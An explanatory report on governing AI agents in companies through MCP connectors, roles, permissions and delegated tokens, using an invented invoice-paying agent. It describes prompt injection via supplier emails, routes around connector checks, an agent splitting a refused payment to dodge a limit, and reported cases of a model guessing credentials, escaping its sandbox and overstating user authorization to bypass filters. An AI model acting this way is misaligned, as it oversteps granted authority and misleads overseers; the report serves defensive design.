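# Tool connectors and roles as control points for AI agents in organizations: identity, permissions and human control

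## Agents, connectors, roles and permissions: the basic parts

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. It is built around a language model, which on its own produces only text. Software around the model turns some of that text into requests to other systems, which lets the agent read a mailbox, update a ledger or start a bank transfer. Each request is a tool call, and the software link that carries it to the outside system is a connector. In an organization, an agent usually gets its connectors because somebody has given it a job, such as sorting support tickets or handling invoices. The job comes with a role, which in computer security means a named set of permissions for a particular function. Organizations that want to control their agents tend to do so through connectors and roles, because a tool call has to pass through a connector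 and the role determines which connectors the agent has.

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began building it in the summer of 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it that November. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. They are a better measure of developers' activity than of how many organizations have an agent at work.

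### An agent that pays invoices

An invented example helps keep the parts distinct. Maya is an accounts-payable clerk who pays suppliers at a company of 500 people. Her agent reads supplier invoices from a shared mailbox, checks them against purchase orders, prepares payments and writes to suppliers. It has four connectors: mail, documents, accounting and payments. The company limits it to 5,000 euros per payment and 20,000 euros a day. A person must approve any change the agent makes to a supplier's bank details, because one altered account number redirects every later payment to that supplier.

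An agent's instructions, tools, connectors and permissions together form its role interface, which defines its job. An instruction such as "match every invoice to a purchase order" influences which actions the model attempts. A permission such as the 5,000-euro payment limit works only if software refuses any larger payment, regardless of what the model has attempted.

### Host, client and server

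MCP divides the path between the model and the outside system into a host, clients and servers, as defined in the project's documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026). The host is the AI application that Maya opens and that runs the model. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. A server is a program that offers an outside system's functions and data in the protocol's format. Maya's host connects to four servers, so it runs four clients. A server can run on her own machine, where it typically serves a single client, or on the provider's machines, where it typically serves many. In everyday use, "connector" means the server together with the link to it.

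Servers can offer tools, which perform actions; resources, which are data for the model to read; and prompts, which are reusable templates for talking to the model. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta that lets servers offer skills as well, announced in its *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). Skills are written guidance, such as a step-by-step workflow, that the server's operator publishes alongside the tools and can update at any time. A payments provider could therefore supply both the tool that moves the money and some of the agent's working instructions, which the company using the agent would otherwise write.

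The three parts also differ in how much information they receive. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, each server receives only the context it needs, and no server can inspect another. The payments server in Maya's case receives a request to pay a certain supplier a certain sum, but not the email that led to the request. It can compare the sum with a limit, but it has little information for checking whether the invoice was genuine. The specification makes the host, which has the full conversation, responsible for connection permissions, user consent and security policy.

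### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the agent has read an invoice for 3,200 euros, found the matching purchase order, and now has to pay.

The model can only request tools that have been described to it, so the client first sends the payments server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a unique name, a plain-language explanation of what the tool does, and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the descriptions from all four servers into one list and gives it to the model. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, in which case the model behind an agent without payment rights would never receive a description of a payment tool.

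The model then picks a tool by name and fills in the inputs. Nothing has yet happened outside the model, which has produced a piece of text in an agreed format and has no line of its own to the bank. The host intercepts the text, works out which server offers that tool, and hands the request to the right client. Without its version fields, the message that the client sends might look like this:

```json
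{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "S-1042",
      "invoice": "7731",
      "amount": 3200,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  }
}
```

Since July 2026, each such message has been independent of the others, because the protocol no longer keeps lasting sessions between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can handle it. When the server is remote, the tool's name also travels in a header, a label on the outside of the message that a network gateway can read without opening the contents. The client details normally include the name of the calling software, which helps with debugging but doesn't prove who is behind the request.

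When the request arrives, the server checks the inputs and translates the request into an operation that the payment system can run. The payment system then runs it. If the server first needs something from Maya, such as a missing detail or a confirmation, it returns a result of type `input_required`. The host asks her for it, and the client resends the original call with her answer attached.

The result returns along the same path, as text or structured data, and the host adds it to the model's context, the material the model reads before it writes its next step. If the model asks for a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the model is unlikely to be able to fix. If the tool exists but rejects the request, as it should for a payment of 6,200 euros, the server returns an explanation. The specification recommends that clients pass this explanation to the model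 so that it can adjust the request and try again.

Paying this invoice took several calls, and the earlier ones count as much as the last. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request, made through a model, that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Opening the shared mailbox meets this definition. It changes nothing in the company's books, but it brings text from strangers into the model's context.

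No person has to take part in this sequence. The Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the situation. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, and it leaves what the person sees, and when, up to each application.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

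A well-formed request can reach the right server and still be one the company would never have wanted. Deciding which requests to accept takes two separate checks: authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorization determines whether that requester may do this particular thing. The payments service can authenticate the request for 6,200 euros as coming from Maya's agent and still have to refuse it because the agent isn't authorized to make that payment.

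A connector commonly authenticates with an access token, a usually short-lived digital credential that it obtains through a sign-in standard called OAuth. The token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of access such as "send mail". Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token but lack the authority for a specific request. They also insist that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorization decision. The model proposes a call, and an enforcement point elsewhere in the system allows or blocks it.

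People use the terms of authorization loosely. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) offers definitions that fit Maya's case. Authority is everything a principal may reach and do, and a principal is anyone or anything whose authority counts in the authorization decision. Maya's authority is everything her job lets her do in the company's systems. A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation, such as creating a payment to an existing supplier. A grant is the part of Maya's authority that she passes to the agent for a task, with conditions attached. Company policy caps the grant, so she could not give the agent a limit of 50,000 euros a day.

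An approval is an explicit yes from a person, either to one sensitive action or to a wider grant. It is easy to confuse with a grant because both involve someone's agreement. Maya makes the grant before the work starts, and it covers payments that nobody has thought of yet. But a person approves a supplier's new bank details only when that change is proposed and they can look at it.

An agent can have a tool without having permission to use it. The payments connector may offer a tool for changing bank details, and that tool may appear in the model's list of tools, even if the agent isn't authorized to use it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish availability, which determines what the agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what it is allowed to do.

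### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, and people get those permissions by holding a role. Maya's company might define a role called "accounts-payable clerk" with permission to read invoices, look up purchase orders and create payments. When she joined, an administrator gave her the role instead of setting her permissions in each system. If she moves to marketing, removing the role removes its permissions. In a company of 500 this saves a lot of work, and an auditor can read the list of roles to understand roughly who can do what. The method is coarse, though, because permission to "create payments" does not by itself distinguish a payment of 40 euros from one of 40,000.

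Attribute-based access control allows or refuses each request based on facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. The agent's payment limits are rules of this kind. They allow a payment only if it is at most 5,000 euros and brings the day's total to no more than 20,000 euros. If the agent has already paid 17,500 euros that day, the invoice for 3,200 euros is within the first limit but would exceed the second by bringing the total to 20,700 euros. The same request would have been allowed that morning. The agent's role has not changed since then, but its permission state has. Permission state is what the agent may still do at a given moment, after accounting for spending, delegation, expiry and withdrawal. These checks depend on current data, so if the recorded total is an hour behind, the rule can approve payments it should refuse.

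The two methods are easy to combine. In Maya's company, the agent's role gives it access to the payments connector, and the attribute rules limit each payment it makes.

### The chain of principals

More than one party helps decide whether the 3,200 euros may leave the account. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers, which apply to the invoice agent as follows.

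| Principal | In Maya's case | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maya | Starts the task and passes on part of her authority |
| Organization | The company | Chooses the model and connectors, sets the limits, issues credentials |
| Main agent | The invoice agent | Plans the work and requests the calls |
| Sub-agent | A helper that matches invoices to purchase orders, if the main agent starts one | Does one piece of the task |
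| Service | The mail, document, accounting and payment systems | Carries out the request or refuses it |

The user comes first in this account because it treats the human as the source of legitimate authority, to whom every later action should be traceable. That order doesn't quite fit employment. Maya can pay suppliers only because the company made her a clerk, so the authority starts with her employer and reaches the agent through her. In practice, the agent's tool call has to fall within both company policy and Maya's own permissions, since she may ask for something the policy forbids, and the company may have connected a tool she has no right to use.

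Authority should shrink further down the chain. The matching helper needs to read invoices and purchase orders but doesn't need payment rights, even though the agent that started it has them. Security researchers call this attenuation. The chain can also branch when a main agent starts several helpers at once, and the branches can merge again.

Permission at one point in the chain does not carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an assistant that prepares a report. It needs separate authorizations to read the records, disclose them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent, and send the finished report. Likewise, the invoice agent's right to open a purchase order does not include the right to email it to the supplier.

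An agent needs authorization to use a service such as the mail system, but that service can also deliver text written by people outside the company. For example, a supplier may write that its bank account has changed and ask for payment to the new one. The agent is authorized to read that message, and the claim may be true, but the supplier is not a principal in this chain and cannot authorize a change to the company's records. Text in a document, message or web page that an agent wrongly takes as an order is called a prompt injection. If the agent acts on the supplier's message in this way, its request to the payments server still comes from the right agent, with a valid token and in the correct format.

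## Why control is placed at the connector, and what escapes it

Organizations put controls at connectors mainly because a connector can refuse a request without relying on the model's judgment. For example, a payments server can reject a payment over the agent's limit even if it can't detect the injected instruction that led to it.

### The argument for controlling connectors

A model affects other systems only through tool calls, and those calls normally pass through something the organization can own or configure, such as the host, a network gateway or the connector's server. Ordinary software there can identify the caller, check the caller's permissions, and block any call they don't allow.

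*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes between how an agent reasons, which depends on its design, and where it can act, which depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses the term "action space" for the set of actions that an agent's tools make possible. An agent that has only tools for analysis cannot move money itself, but it can deceive its user, which may be enough to cause a loss. If the agent wrongly tells Maya that an invoice matches its purchase order and she pays it by hand, the money is lost without the payment going through a connector.

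Ownership matters because Maya's company probably rents its model. The company cannot inspect how the model reaches a decision, and it may switch to another developer's model next year. A payment limit enforced in the company's own software stays in place when the model changes.

The argument relies on two old principles of computer security. Complete mediation means checking every access to a protected resource. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its work needs. Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by authorizing each tool call separately, so a broad credential issued in the morning doesn't determine what the agent may do all day. Both principles are necessary, because checking every payment achieves little if the agent may pay any sum to anyone, and even a tight limit gives little protection when software checks it only at sign-in.

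Zhou and Zhang point out that both principles are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. An agent chooses its own route to a goal, and different routes need different permissions. To find a purchase order, Maya's agent might open one document or search the whole archive, and nobody knows beforehand which. A single call can also trigger effects in other services, beyond the point where it was checked.

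The argument for placing control at the connector holds only if every call passes the check, the organization knows who is calling, it understands what the call will do, and a refusal stays in effect. Each of these four conditions sometimes fails in practice.

### Routes around the connector

Suppose the agent needs to pay a 6,200-euro invoice and the company enforces its payment limit only at the payments connector. The limit applies only if the agent pays through that connector.

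| Route to the payment | Does the agent's 5,000-euro limit apply? | What else restricts the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The company's payments connector | Yes, and the payment fails | The payment system's own rules |
| A browser signed in to the bank as Maya | No | The bank's limits on Maya's account |
| A command-line script with a stored key | No | Whatever the key allows |
| A connector that Maya installed on her laptop | No, unless the company manages it | The permissions of the account it uses |

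Employees create these routes for convenience. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as common for agents to run on people's own computers, using those people's local accounts and permissions. Such an agent can impersonate the employee and access whatever the employee can. It is also hard for the organization to keep a central list of agents when each one runs on somebody's laptop.

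Using MCP doesn't guarantee that a tool call passes through a company checkpoint. The host can start an MCP server as a process on the same computer and exchange messages with it directly, so a gateway on the company network never receives the call. According to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such a local server "runs with your user account permissions". If the agent can also open a command line, it can run programs without using a dedicated MCP tool.

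When an agent operates the bank's website through Maya's browser session, it uses pages designed for people, and the bank may have no reliable way to tell its clicks from hers. Stein expects more agent activity in such settings and mentions proposals for agent IDs, which would let a service recognize an agent.

A company may also have agents it doesn't know about, often called shadow AI. Security staff can search computers for configuration files, which *Detecting Shadow AI* treats as evidence of an installed agent even when it isn't running. They can also look for the processes that an active agent starts, including its servers, command lines and browsers. These searches produce an inventory of agents but don't restrict what the agents do. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes modifying agents' configuration files, so those files need protection too.

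Companies can close some of these routes. NIST suggests running local agents inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, and Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that intercept browser requests or confine server processes. Companies can also enforce the payment limit in the payment system itself, since every route ends there. But the payment system can apply the agent's limit only if it can identify the agent as the caller. If the agent acts through Maya's browser session, the system would apply Maya's limit instead.

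### Knowing who is calling

When an agent uses an employee's password, the service can't tell the agent from the employee. Giving the agent its own credential helps, but many credentials prove only that the caller has them. NIST makes this point about static keys and bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains a copy.

Attackers exploited this in August 2025. Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams from Salesloft, held access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep records about their own customers. From about 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of those records, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to get into a small number of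 Google Workspace mailboxes, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* connects the token theft to a compromise on GitHub, a service where developers store code. It also reports that most of the stolen data was business contact information, such as names, phone numbers and job titles. According to the security company Wiz, Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's integration with Workspace, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and took the app off Salesforce's marketplace. Customers were advised to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, not only those for Salesforce.

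The attackers used valid tokens, so the receiving systems accepted their calls and nobody had to trick a model. The incident counts as much against placing control at the connector as for it. One supplier's stored tokens opened the accounts of hundreds of companies, but revoking them closed that access without any change to the chat agent's behaviour. Revocation couldn't recover the records the attackers had already copied, and tokens with narrower permissions would have left them less to copy.

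### Understanding what a call will do

An organization can check a call only if it knows what the call does. `create_payment` is fairly easy to check, because it takes a supplier and a sum, and a rule can compare the sum with a limit. A tool that clicks on a point on the screen is much harder to check, because the same click might open an invoice or confirm a transfer, and the coordinates don't show which.

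Stein's study suggests that developers increasingly install tools of the harder kind. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act by changing something outside the agent. Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time.

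Action tools were 36% of the published tools, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of those general-purpose downloads, 94% were of tools that could act. Stein also found that the number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

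Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and credited each download to every tool on the server. The figures count installations, not how often agents called a tool, and they leave out private connectors and many remotely hosted ones, which a company's invoice agent might well use. The human experts also agreed with the model less often, 72% of the time, on whether a tool was general-purpose. The study is good evidence of what developers install and try out, but much weaker evidence of what agents do inside companies.

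The paper's conclusion about governance doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern because their uses and risks are clear. A cryptocurrency transfer tool does only that, whereas a browser tool can download a necessary file or malware. Having a person review every use of the browser tool would soon become a lot of work.

A narrow tool can also do something other than its description suggests. The server's publisher can change the tool after the company has approved it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends keeping a registry of approved tool definitions, so that a changed definition raises an alarm. This wouldn't catch new code behind an unchanged definition.

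Even a well-understood call can have an uncertain result. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the payments server pays a supplier 3,200 euros and its reply gets lost, an identical second call might pay the supplier again, since both calls are within the limit. A rule allowing one payment per invoice would prevent the duplicate, but someone would have to foresee the problem to add that rule in time.

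### Making a refusal hold

When the payments server refuses to pay 6,200 euros, the model receives the explanation and may try something else. The agent might usefully ask Maya to handle the invoice, but it might instead split the bill into two payments of 3,100 euros, which together still fit under the daily limit. The company wanted a person to deal with large invoices, but its rule covered only large payments. To prevent this, the rule has to apply to the total for an invoice.

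An agent may also look for another way in. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent can exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody manages them any more. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report Anthropic published with the models, describes two cases from 2026 that show the risk is real.

In one case, some computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related cheating then appeared in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use training environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs. In the other case, an outside tester observed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic describes these as isolated cases and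 has added measures of sandbox escape to its automated audit.

Both happened in training or testing, so they don't show how often agents behave this way at work. They suggest that a company shouldn't count on an agent stopping at the first refusal. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which Fable 5.1 worked around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The payments server at Maya's company therefore shouldn't accept the agent's statement that she approved something. Her approval should reach the server by a path that the model can't write to.

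### Borrowed authority

All four conditions can hold and the company can still lose money or data. A supplier can't open the company's document store, but Maya's agent can. Suppose the supplier emails the shared mailbox to ask what one of its competitors charges, and the agent looks up the price and replies. The document server confirms that the agent may read purchase orders, and the mail server confirms that it may write to suppliers, but nothing checks whether the supplier may have the information.

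Security researchers call the agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Surapani and colleagues explain that the problem returns with agents because each tool call involves several separate parties, and checking one reveals little about the others.

They treat prompt injection as a form of the same problem. Text from outside has no authority of its own, but an agent that obeys it acts with Maya's authority. In their account, a sound decision requires knowing who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the proposed action came from. An ordinary token check covers only the first. It can establish that the agent may email suppliers, but not whether a supplier's message should have prompted this particular email.

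Tracing where text came from isn't enough to control an agent, because the agent has to let text from outsiders influence its calls. For example, when it pays a supplier, it takes the amount from the supplier's invoice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that can serve as evidence and a source that has the authority to approve an action. An invoice can supply the amount due, but it shouldn't be able to change the bank account the payment goes to.

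If we see injection as an authorization failure, authorization rules also count as a defence. Training a model to ignore injected instructions makes successful attacks rarer, and an authorization rule, such as one about bank accounts, limits the damage from attacks that still succeed.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Models have become much better at resisting these attacks, though the results depend heavily on who is attacking. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could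 read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a real-world rate.

The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, built a benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's September card gives the results for newer systems. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, the success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most other models it was between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard safety filters on and the other models through their public services, which may have extra protection.

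Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a screen and 0.0% of the time in the tool-use scenarios. The scenarios differ, so the interface may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result gives a company another reason to prefer a payments connector to a browser signed in to the bank.

Anthropic also reports harder and more specialized tests of Fable 5.1. The figures below are shares of individual attempts.

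| Setting | Attacks used | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a screen | Attacker tuned to the test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Writing code | Stronger attacker, tuned to the test scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Fable 5.1 passes certain requests to an older model when a safety filter flags them, and all the successful attacks in the coding test came through that older model. Customers would get the same combination of models, so the failures count. However, the attacker had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, far more help than most real attackers would have.

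TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 models, which fall between 2.94% and 3.77% for instructions hidden in outside content. They come from a different set of tests than Anthropic's, so the two aren't directly comparable.

A low success rate is less reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and at a success rate of 0.1%, one attempt would succeed on average. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on a test in which some 6,000 attacks failed, considers the new training effective but argues that the result doesn't guarantee protection against a more skilled attacker. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause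 irreversible damage. Maya's company therefore needs to consider what a successful attack could do, which depends largely on the permissions at its connectors.

### When harmless permissions combine

Data can leak even when no single permission is excessive. The agent needs to read purchase orders to check invoices, and it needs to email suppliers to ask about missing details. Together, those permissions let it send one supplier another's prices. Anthropic says that any agent that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf is exposed to prompt injection.

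Checking calls one at a time won't reliably catch this, because each call is acceptable on its own. The check has to depend on what the agent has already read. For example, after the agent opens a competitor's purchase order, the company could block the agent's outgoing mail until a person has looked at the draft. It could also divide the work between agents, so that the one that reads the documents can't write to anyone outside the company.

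Both measures have drawbacks. The rule would delay many innocent emails, and dividing the work fails if the reading agent can pass everything to the writing agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that records an agent's session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that decisions are made one at a time. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limiting accumulated access and enforcing rules while the agent is running as the field's two main unresolved gaps.

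### The limits of permissions

A commenter on NIST's post objected to the whole approach: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The objection is a strong one. An ordinary program with the right to create payments creates the ones its programmers specified, but an agent with the same right decides each time which payment to make, so it is much harder to predict from its permissions what it will do.

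But a permission can cover more than access to a tool. Permission to "create payments" might by itself let an agent send any sum to any account, so the company can also check the arguments of each call, meaning the inputs that the model filled in. It can require that the supplier already be in its records, that the bank account match the approved one, and that the invoice correspond to an open purchase order. It can also cap total payments at 20,000 euros a day. Even an agent that had gone completely wrong could then pay out no more than that through the connector, and only to accounts the company had already approved.

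Argument checks work best when the harm shows up in a field that software can compare with a record. They do little to catch a correct-looking invoice for goods that never arrived. Software can easily check who will receive an email, but checking whether the text gives away the company's negotiating position is much harder. A tool that clicks on a screen may provide almost nothing useful to compare.

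Much the same is true of employees. Maya's permissions don't ensure that she uses them well, so her employer also relies on her training, her wish to keep her job and colleagues who would notice something odd. It has fewer such assurances about an agent, which is a reason to give the agent narrower permissions than Maya has and to keep a person involved where the harm wouldn't show up in any field.

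## Whose identity the agent uses when it calls a tool

A company can give an agent narrower permissions than Maya has only if its systems can distinguish the agent from Maya, which depends on the identity the agent uses for each tool call. The agent can use Maya's login, present a token that names both of them, or use its own account. For a call to the payments service, these options differ as follows.

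| Arrangement | Identity the service receives | Permissions that apply | Name in the service's log | When Maya leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's login | Maya | All of Maya's | Maya | The agent stops when the company closes her account, unless it also holds keys that outlast the account |
| Token naming both | Maya, with the agent acting for her | The part of Maya's authority that the token carries, within any limits on the agent | Both, if the service records both | The agent should get no new tokens for her, but one it already holds may work until it expires |
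| The agent's own account | The agent | The agent's own | The agent | The agent keeps working |

### Using Maya's login

Maya could give the agent her password, or run it on her laptop inside her own user account. Both options appeal mainly because they take little setup. NIST objects that sharing a credential undermines accountability, which is much of the reason for having people sign in at all. The damage is greatest where an organization needs non-repudiation, meaning proof of who authorized a transaction that is strong enough that the person can't credibly deny it later. NIST's example is financial transactions. If the agent pays 4,900 euros to the wrong supplier under Maya's login, the log entry looks the same as if she had made the payment herself, so neither she nor the company can prove whether she did.

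Signing an agent in as a person also weakens approvals. If Maya's account can approve changes to suppliers' bank details, an agent signed in as Maya can approve a change itself, and the system will record that a human approved it.

Running the agent in Maya's local user account raises the same problem of accountability. NIST adds that such an agent may run commands that the user neither understood nor agreed to. Local agents also lead people to store permanent keys on the machine, according to NIST, which finds these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A key that Maya created for her agent may keep working after the company closes her account, because some services issue keys that don't depend on anyone's sign-in.

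An agent can impersonate someone without having their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard on the subject, describes a token that identifies only the person, so the service can't distinguish the agent from that person. The issuer can limit the token to certain operations, a short period or a single use. That makes it much safer than a password, but the log still contains only the person's name.

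### Acting on Maya's behalf

The same standard describes an alternative, delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and uses some of Maya's rights as her representative. The token then names both of them. A simplified one for the invoice agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796461200,
  "scope": "payments.create",
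  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent@company.example"
  }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a piece of information that the issuer vouches for. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor, `act`, is the agent itself. The other claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the token's expiry time and scope. Issuers typically sign tokens, so the agent can't remove its own name without invalidating the signature.

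The agent gets this token through an exchange. Suppose Maya has signed in and the agent holds a token that represents her, which the standard calls the subject token. The agent also has an actor token, which establishes its own identity. It sends both to the company's authorization server, which issues access tokens, and specifies the service and scope it needs. The server validates both tokens and can check whether the agent may act for Maya. Her token may include a `may_act` claim that names the agent as allowed to do so. If the request satisfies company policy, the server issues a new token for the payments service. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute.

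A company that uses token exchange doesn't automatically get delegation. If the agent sends only Maya's token, the result is impersonation. Even if the agent also sends its own token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both Maya and the agent. The company should therefore check the tokens its services receive.

The payments service can use the two names to check that Maya may create payments and that this payment is within the agent's 5,000-euro limit. The standard provides the names but doesn't specify how to combine the two sets of rules, so someone at the company still has to configure both checks.

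When Maya leaves, cancelling her token doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's, because the one-time exchange creates no lasting link between them. Short token lifetimes limit the problem, but the server may also give the agent a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens and keep working while she is offline. The company has to cancel the refresh token as well.

Delegation can continue down a chain. If the invoice agent hands work to its matching helper, the helper's token can name the helper as the current actor, with the invoice agent nested inside as an earlier one. Services may log the earlier actors, but the standard forbids using them in access decisions. So if an earlier agent in the token is compromised, the document server can't refuse the helper's request for that reason. Surapani and colleagues want services to consider the whole chain when deciding on access, which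 this standard doesn't allow.

### Proving which program is running

An agent in a cloud system can get its actor token without a permanent key by using workload identity, which gives a running program credentials based on where and how it runs.

The best-known framework for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It gives each program a name, which for the invoice agent might be `spiffe://company.example/agents/invoice`. A provisioning system checks facts about the program and its surroundings, such as the platform it runs on, then issues a short-lived credential for that name and renews it automatically. In most SPIFFE formats, the credential is tied to a cryptographic key, so the program can prove that it holds the key rather than just present a token that could have been copied.

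Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend this approach for agents. They also say the language model must never have access to the credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. The surrounding software authenticates the agent instead.

Workload identity proves which program is calling, but not for whom. If Maya and a colleague both use the invoice agent, it can have the same SPIFFE name for both of them. The name also stays the same if a supplier's email has misled the agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend separating the credential that identifies the program from the authority to take a particular action. The invoice agent could use its SPIFFE credential to identify itself to the authorization server, then receive a token that also identifies Maya and limits what it may do for her, so that the SPIFFE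 credential alone doesn't give it broad access.

### Giving the agent its own account

Some work isn't done on behalf of one particular person. Invoices reach the shared mailbox at night and during Maya's holidays, and several clerks may give the agent instructions. An agent with its own account can handle these invoices without using anyone else's authority.

Claude Tag, which is still in public beta and puts Anthropic's Claude into the workplace chat program Slack, works this way in shared channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for not having Claude act as the user there. Agents respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off, and when several people direct one agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones.

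Claude instead has its own account in each connected system, and administrators decide what it can reach in each channel. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." Someone in a channel can therefore ask Claude to read a code repository that they can't open themselves. If Maya's company connected its purchase orders to a finance department channel, a temporary worker in that channel could get a purchase order through Claude in the same way.

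Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual and says that administrators can set each channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. On Enterprise plans, they can also restrict who may call on Claude. But the same article reports that, in Anthropic's experience with its own product, the teams that get the most out of Claude grant broad access at first and cut it back later. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, and a company connecting a payments service would do better to start with narrow access. Anthropic also plans a check that would allow an action only if both the channel's permissions and the requesting person's permit it, which would largely remove the temporary worker's shortcut.

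The rule that access follows the channel has exceptions. In a one-to-one message, a user with a connected Claude account works through their own connectors and credentials. In June, Anthropic wrote that a shared channel could never become a way into someone's private documents, because no personal credentials were involved. But according to the current documentation, Claude can use a person's own connectors for a task in a channel once that person agrees. Anthropic says this work runs with the person's permissions and appears under their name.

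Other people in the channel can't use those connectors, and their requests run with the channel's own access, but they can read whatever Claude posts there. Anthropic says it designed Claude to treat their messages during such a task as information, not instructions. This protection depends on the model's behaviour rather than on an enforced permission.

When an agent has a separate account, its actions are easy to find in a log, but the log may not show who requested them. On GitHub, Claude's proposed code changes link back to the Slack conversation that prompted them. In other connected services, Anthropic says, the log shows the service account. An investigator would probably have to match that entry with records from Slack or Anthropic to learn who made the request.

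### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra is an identity provider, the system an organization uses to sign people in and decide which applications they may use. According to Microsoft, its Agent ID feature lets an agent act independently, using a token with itself as the subject, or by delegation, using a token with a user as the subject and the agent as the actor. Maya's company could use a delegated token when she asks for a payment and an agent-only token when the agent sorts the mailbox overnight.

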